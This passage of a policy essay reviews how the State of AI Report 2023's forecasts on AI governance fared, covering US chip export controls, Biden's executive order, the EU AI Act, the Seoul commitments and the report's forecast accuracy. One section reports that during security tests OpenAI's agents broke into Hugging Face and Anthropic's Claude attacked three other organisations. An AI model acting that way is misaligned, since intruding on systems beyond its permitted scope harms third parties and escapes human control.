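In December 2024 the government also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. After investigators found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks to help chip manufacturers and packaging companies comply. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 to license AI chips worldwide, but in May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would scrap the rule.

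Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July the government said it would grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

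In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay within a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold the government used to stop A800 sales in 2023.

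Controls then spread beyond shipments of chips. A US directive of June 2026 restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that, since 19 November 2026, companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau had identified this route in October 2023, three years before the rule, so this is a good example of the catching up that Benaich's team described.

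### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese labs comes from the labs themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times (2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If Huawei could easily replace those chips, Moonshot would have less reason to worry. However, this is a forecast, and a company that wants looser rules may exaggerate.

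The case against the controls rests on what Chinese labs have achieved. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication to help cope with the slower connections. On this view, the controls led Chinese engineers to work more efficiently and gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already warned that the US risked weakening its own manufacturers (slide 129).

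But DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023 because the first rule didn't cover them. V3 therefore shows how little that rule held back a skilled team, but it doesn't show what Chinese labs could have done if the rule had been tight from the start. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is also an imperfect measure of the controls' effect, since labs can learn from rivals' publications and train on the outputs of their models.

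The controls fairly clearly limited the computing power Chinese companies could get, but how much they slowed Chinese models is much less clear. The small gap in late 2026 suggests a delay of months rather than many years. Shortages may matter more as labs need chips to serve millions of users and run many AI agents, as well as to train a model.

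## What happened to the rules and the report's forecasts after October 2023

The United States adopted binding rules for the largest AI models eighteen days after the State of AI Report 2023 came out, but the rules lasted less than fifteen months. The EU's rules came later and are still in place. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

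President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies, but one section used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry, to impose requirements on companies. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training run, how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

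In the State of AI Report 2024, Benaich and Chalmers write that the White House had decided to make the July 2023 promises "binding". This overstates what the executive order did. It made companies disclose test results to the government, but it did not oblige them to keep their other promises or to hold back a model that did badly. They also describe the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations as slightly more than GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra used. It was about five times the public estimate for GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) and twice the one for Gemini Ultra (5 × 10²⁵). Like the July promises, the reporting rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

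The Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again in South Korea and France, but accepted no other obligations. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that states should help test models before release. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own.

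On 5 November, Benaich, Chalmers and Gurau wrote in Air Street Press (2023) that the summit had "defied expectations" and shown Britain's power to bring countries together. They meant the expectations of British political journalists, who, they said, had looked forward to an embarrassment. By that standard the verdict is fair, since getting the United States and China to sign the same text was an achievement. They do not mention in the piece that Hogarth, their former co-author, led the taskforce. They report that some start-up founders thought the government's focus on safety was distracting it from putting AI to use.

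### The EU's final rules for general-purpose models

The same newsletter expressed doubt that the AI Act would pass in 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, with a compromise that set two tiers of rules for these models. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

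Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models to this category. The provider of such a model must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

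Slide 124 of the 2023 report gave four examples of what the EU required of foundation models. They fared differently in the final text:

| Duty on slide 124 | In the final Act |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Disclosure that content is AI-generated | Kept, in a separate article on transparency |
| Safeguards against illegal content | No longer a separate duty |
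| Summary of copyrighted training data | Extended to all training data and all general-purpose models |

The duty that Parliament had wanted for every foundation model therefore applies to only a few, and a duty meant for generative AI now applies to all general-purpose models. Anyone who used slide 124 as a guide to the final law would have overestimated the duties of small-model makers. The extra rules depend on how capable a model is, with computing power as a rough measure. In the 2024 edition, Benaich and Chalmers wrongly say that these rules cover models used in "a sensitive environment". The Act deals with sensitive uses under its separate rules for high-risk systems.

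GPT-4 was probably above the EU's threshold but below the American one, which is ten times higher. Strong models can fall below both. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters used for each token (a fragment of text), times the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 competed with the leading American models of 2024 on a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. This supports the team's complaint about performance thresholds, although the Commission can also add models by decision, which Biden's order did not allow for.

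### The Seoul promises and the grade for global governance

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each framework would define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This was more concrete than anything in the White House promises because it set a condition for stopping. But each company chose its own level and would face no penalty for ignoring its framework.

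Five months later, Benaich and Chalmers graded the 2023 report's ten forecasts. They marked the forecast "We see limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments" YES, reasoning that the Bletchley and Seoul commitments were still voluntary and high-level.

The governance forecast was a fairly safe one. In October 2023 the G7, the EU and the United States were drafting voluntary codes, and states seldom conclude a treaty within a year of first discussing it. The word "limited" also leaves a lot to the grader's judgment. In reviewing its own accuracy, the State of AI Report promises forecasts with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and warns that predicting "nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". The governance forecast comes rather close to that. Another of the ten forecasts was much riskier. It predicted that at least one of two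 named regulators, one American and one British, would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and both did.

The best evidence against the YES grade is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first legally binding international agreement on the subject. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, but the reason given for the grade doesn't mention it. The grade is probably still right, since too few countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect, and it exempts national security and lets governments choose how to apply it to private companies. But the convention was more than a high-level voluntary commitment, and an outside grader might have asked why it didn't change the grade.

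The State of AI Report openly acknowledges that it grades its own forecasts. It also states that it never edits a forecast after publication, but the 2024 deck reworded one from 2023, which had predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models. The website's full list, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), notes that the deck broadened this to "acquires or builds" and then scored it as a hit. The evidence was that Altman was reportedly raising money and that big technology companies were designing their own chips. Neither is an acquisition, so the forecast failed under its original wording, and the 2023 edition's score falls from five hits in ten to four.

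### How Washington returned to voluntary promises

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 edition had warned of this. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it.

State laws kept the threshold after the order ended. In September 2025 California passed a law for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must publish their safety frameworks, and all of them must report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law in December. Technology companies and the White House wanted a single federal standard, and in May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

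Trump then issued an order in December 2025 that directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the dispute went back to Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that, in exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws but went further in regulating AI companies, with a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models.

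Neither draft was law when the White House turned to the companies again. In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord improves on the promises of July 2023 by including independent audits. But it is voluntary, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) indicates, and creates no legal duties. A company could therefore still ignore what outside evaluators found, which was the main objection on slide 125.

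Trump's order of 2 June 2026 has the same weakness. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) says it invites developers to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Biden's order required developers to give the government their test results. Access to a model is more useful, since the government's own experts can look for dangers that the developer missed, but developers can refuse to give it under the new order.

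*State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the US government as "asserting control over frontier AI". Its best example is the directive that used export law to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. On safety, the federal government still mostly asked for voluntary cooperation.

### Whether the companies kept their word

The best study of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score the public disclosures of 16 companies, the original 15 plus Apple, which joined in 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

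The researchers could score only public information, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail, so a zero here doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected. The low scores do show that outsiders could not check this promise two years after the companies made it. This is a serious defect because the system's only sanction is public embarrassment.

The evidence is patchier on whether three labs gave Britain the early access they had promised. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading labs had still not let the AI Safety Institute test models before release. By October 2024 Anthropic had given the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind had provided some of its Gemini models, according to Benaich and Chalmers. In December the British and American institutes published tests of OpenAI's o1 that they had run before its release.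 All three labs eventually gave some access, but they still decided which models to share and when.

The Labour government elected in 2024 said it would turn such promises into law, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians wrote a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing full safety information, but they could do little else.

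### Later summits and China's missing law

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, though China signed it. A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed another non-binding text. The UN made some institutional progress in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, a small version of the climate-panel model on slide 126. No government has adopted the inspectorate that OpenAI and Guterres favoured. The forecast of limited progress would therefore get the same grade today.

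China never passed the national AI law that the team had expected in 2023 to come "later this year". The State Council listed a draft again in its 2024 plan but dropped it from the 2025 plan. The legislature instead added an article on AI, in force since January 2026, to the Cybersecurity Law. Government agencies continued to issue narrower rules, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content.

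Regulators also tightened the existing rules. In November 2023 Air Street Press described new guidelines under which officials would inspect random samples of training data and ask a model politically sensitive questions. A model could fail by answering the wrong questions or by refusing too many harmless ones. The team thought such tests would make life "very difficult" for developers if they became law. Benaich and Chalmers noted that by 2024 companies had to pass tests with tens of thousands of questions before releasing a model. Chinese labs still went on to make the best open-weight models in the world, so the burden seems to have been bearable, at least for companies that could afford the staff.

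### The first test of the EU's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Companies could follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they complied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta rejected it. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

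The first cases may concern events of that same summer. During security tests, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. But in December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

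The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is a difficulty for the Commission because both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter suggested the Commission could get around the exemption by arguing that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. That argument would probably be easier to make if the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe, because its provider would have a continuing duty to manage its risks. If the exemption holds, the EU's strictest rules will not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

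### Two forecasts about the AI Act

The forecast that enforcement problems would keep other countries from copying the AI Act appeared only in Perrigo's TIME article and was never graded. A year would have been too short to test it, because in October 2024 the Act had been in force for ten weeks and none of its duties applied yet. Over a longer period, the predicted outcome looks about right, though the stated cause does not. South Korea passed a lighter law with some similar features in December 2024, while Canada's bill, which was the most similar to the EU's law in the 2023 report, lapsed in January 2025. Governments were turning away from the European model well before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, probably more because they feared losing investment than because of enforcement problems.

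The 2024 edition made a related forecast that early implementation would be softer than expected because lawmakers worried that they had overreached. The 2025 edition graded it a partial success, because the Commission was phasing in the duties and relying on a voluntary code first. This is weak evidence, since the Act already contained the staggered dates and the codes of practice at the time of the forecast. Better evidence came six weeks after the grade, in November 2025, when the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The EU adopted a delay the following year. The forecast was roughly right but slightly early, although the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

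### The record of the whole series

Through the 2026 edition, the authors had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. By the State of AI Report's own count, that is 48% for full hits alone and 57% if a partial counts as half. The website files seven of them under policy:

| Edition | Forecast | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An elected politician backs regulating AI labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
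| 2023 | A US or UK regulator investigates the Microsoft–OpenAI deal | Hit |
| 2023 | Global governance stays largely voluntary | Hit |
| 2023 | A generative AI company faces an investigation over misuse in the US election | Partial |
| 2024 | The AI Act's early implementation is softer than expected | Partial |
| 2024 | Labs change how they collect data as court cases reach trial | Hit |
| 2025 | Trump bans state AI laws by order and the Supreme Court strikes the order down | Partial |

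Some of the partial grades are generous. For example, the reason given for the election grade is "Not yet, but there's still time", which ordinarily means the event had not happened.

The State of AI Report's forecasts do worse on geopolitics, scoring 38% when a partial counts as half. That figure comes from its authors' July 2026 analysis of the 59 graded forecasts in the 2018 to 2024 editions. They classed only four as geopolitics, with one hit, one partial and two misses. The 2025 edition added one hit, one partial and one miss, which raises the rate to 43% of seven. The authors filed a failed 2018 forecast about Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies in the US-China trade war under hardware. Counting it as geopolitics would have lowered the July figure to 30%.

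Policy and geopolitics together account for 14 forecasts, a slightly more reliable sample. Five were fully correct, or 36%, compared with 51% of all the others. Giving half credit for partly correct forecasts narrows the gap to 54% against 58%. So whether the forecasts were less accurate about governments than about technology depends largely on how much credit the report's own partial grades deserve.
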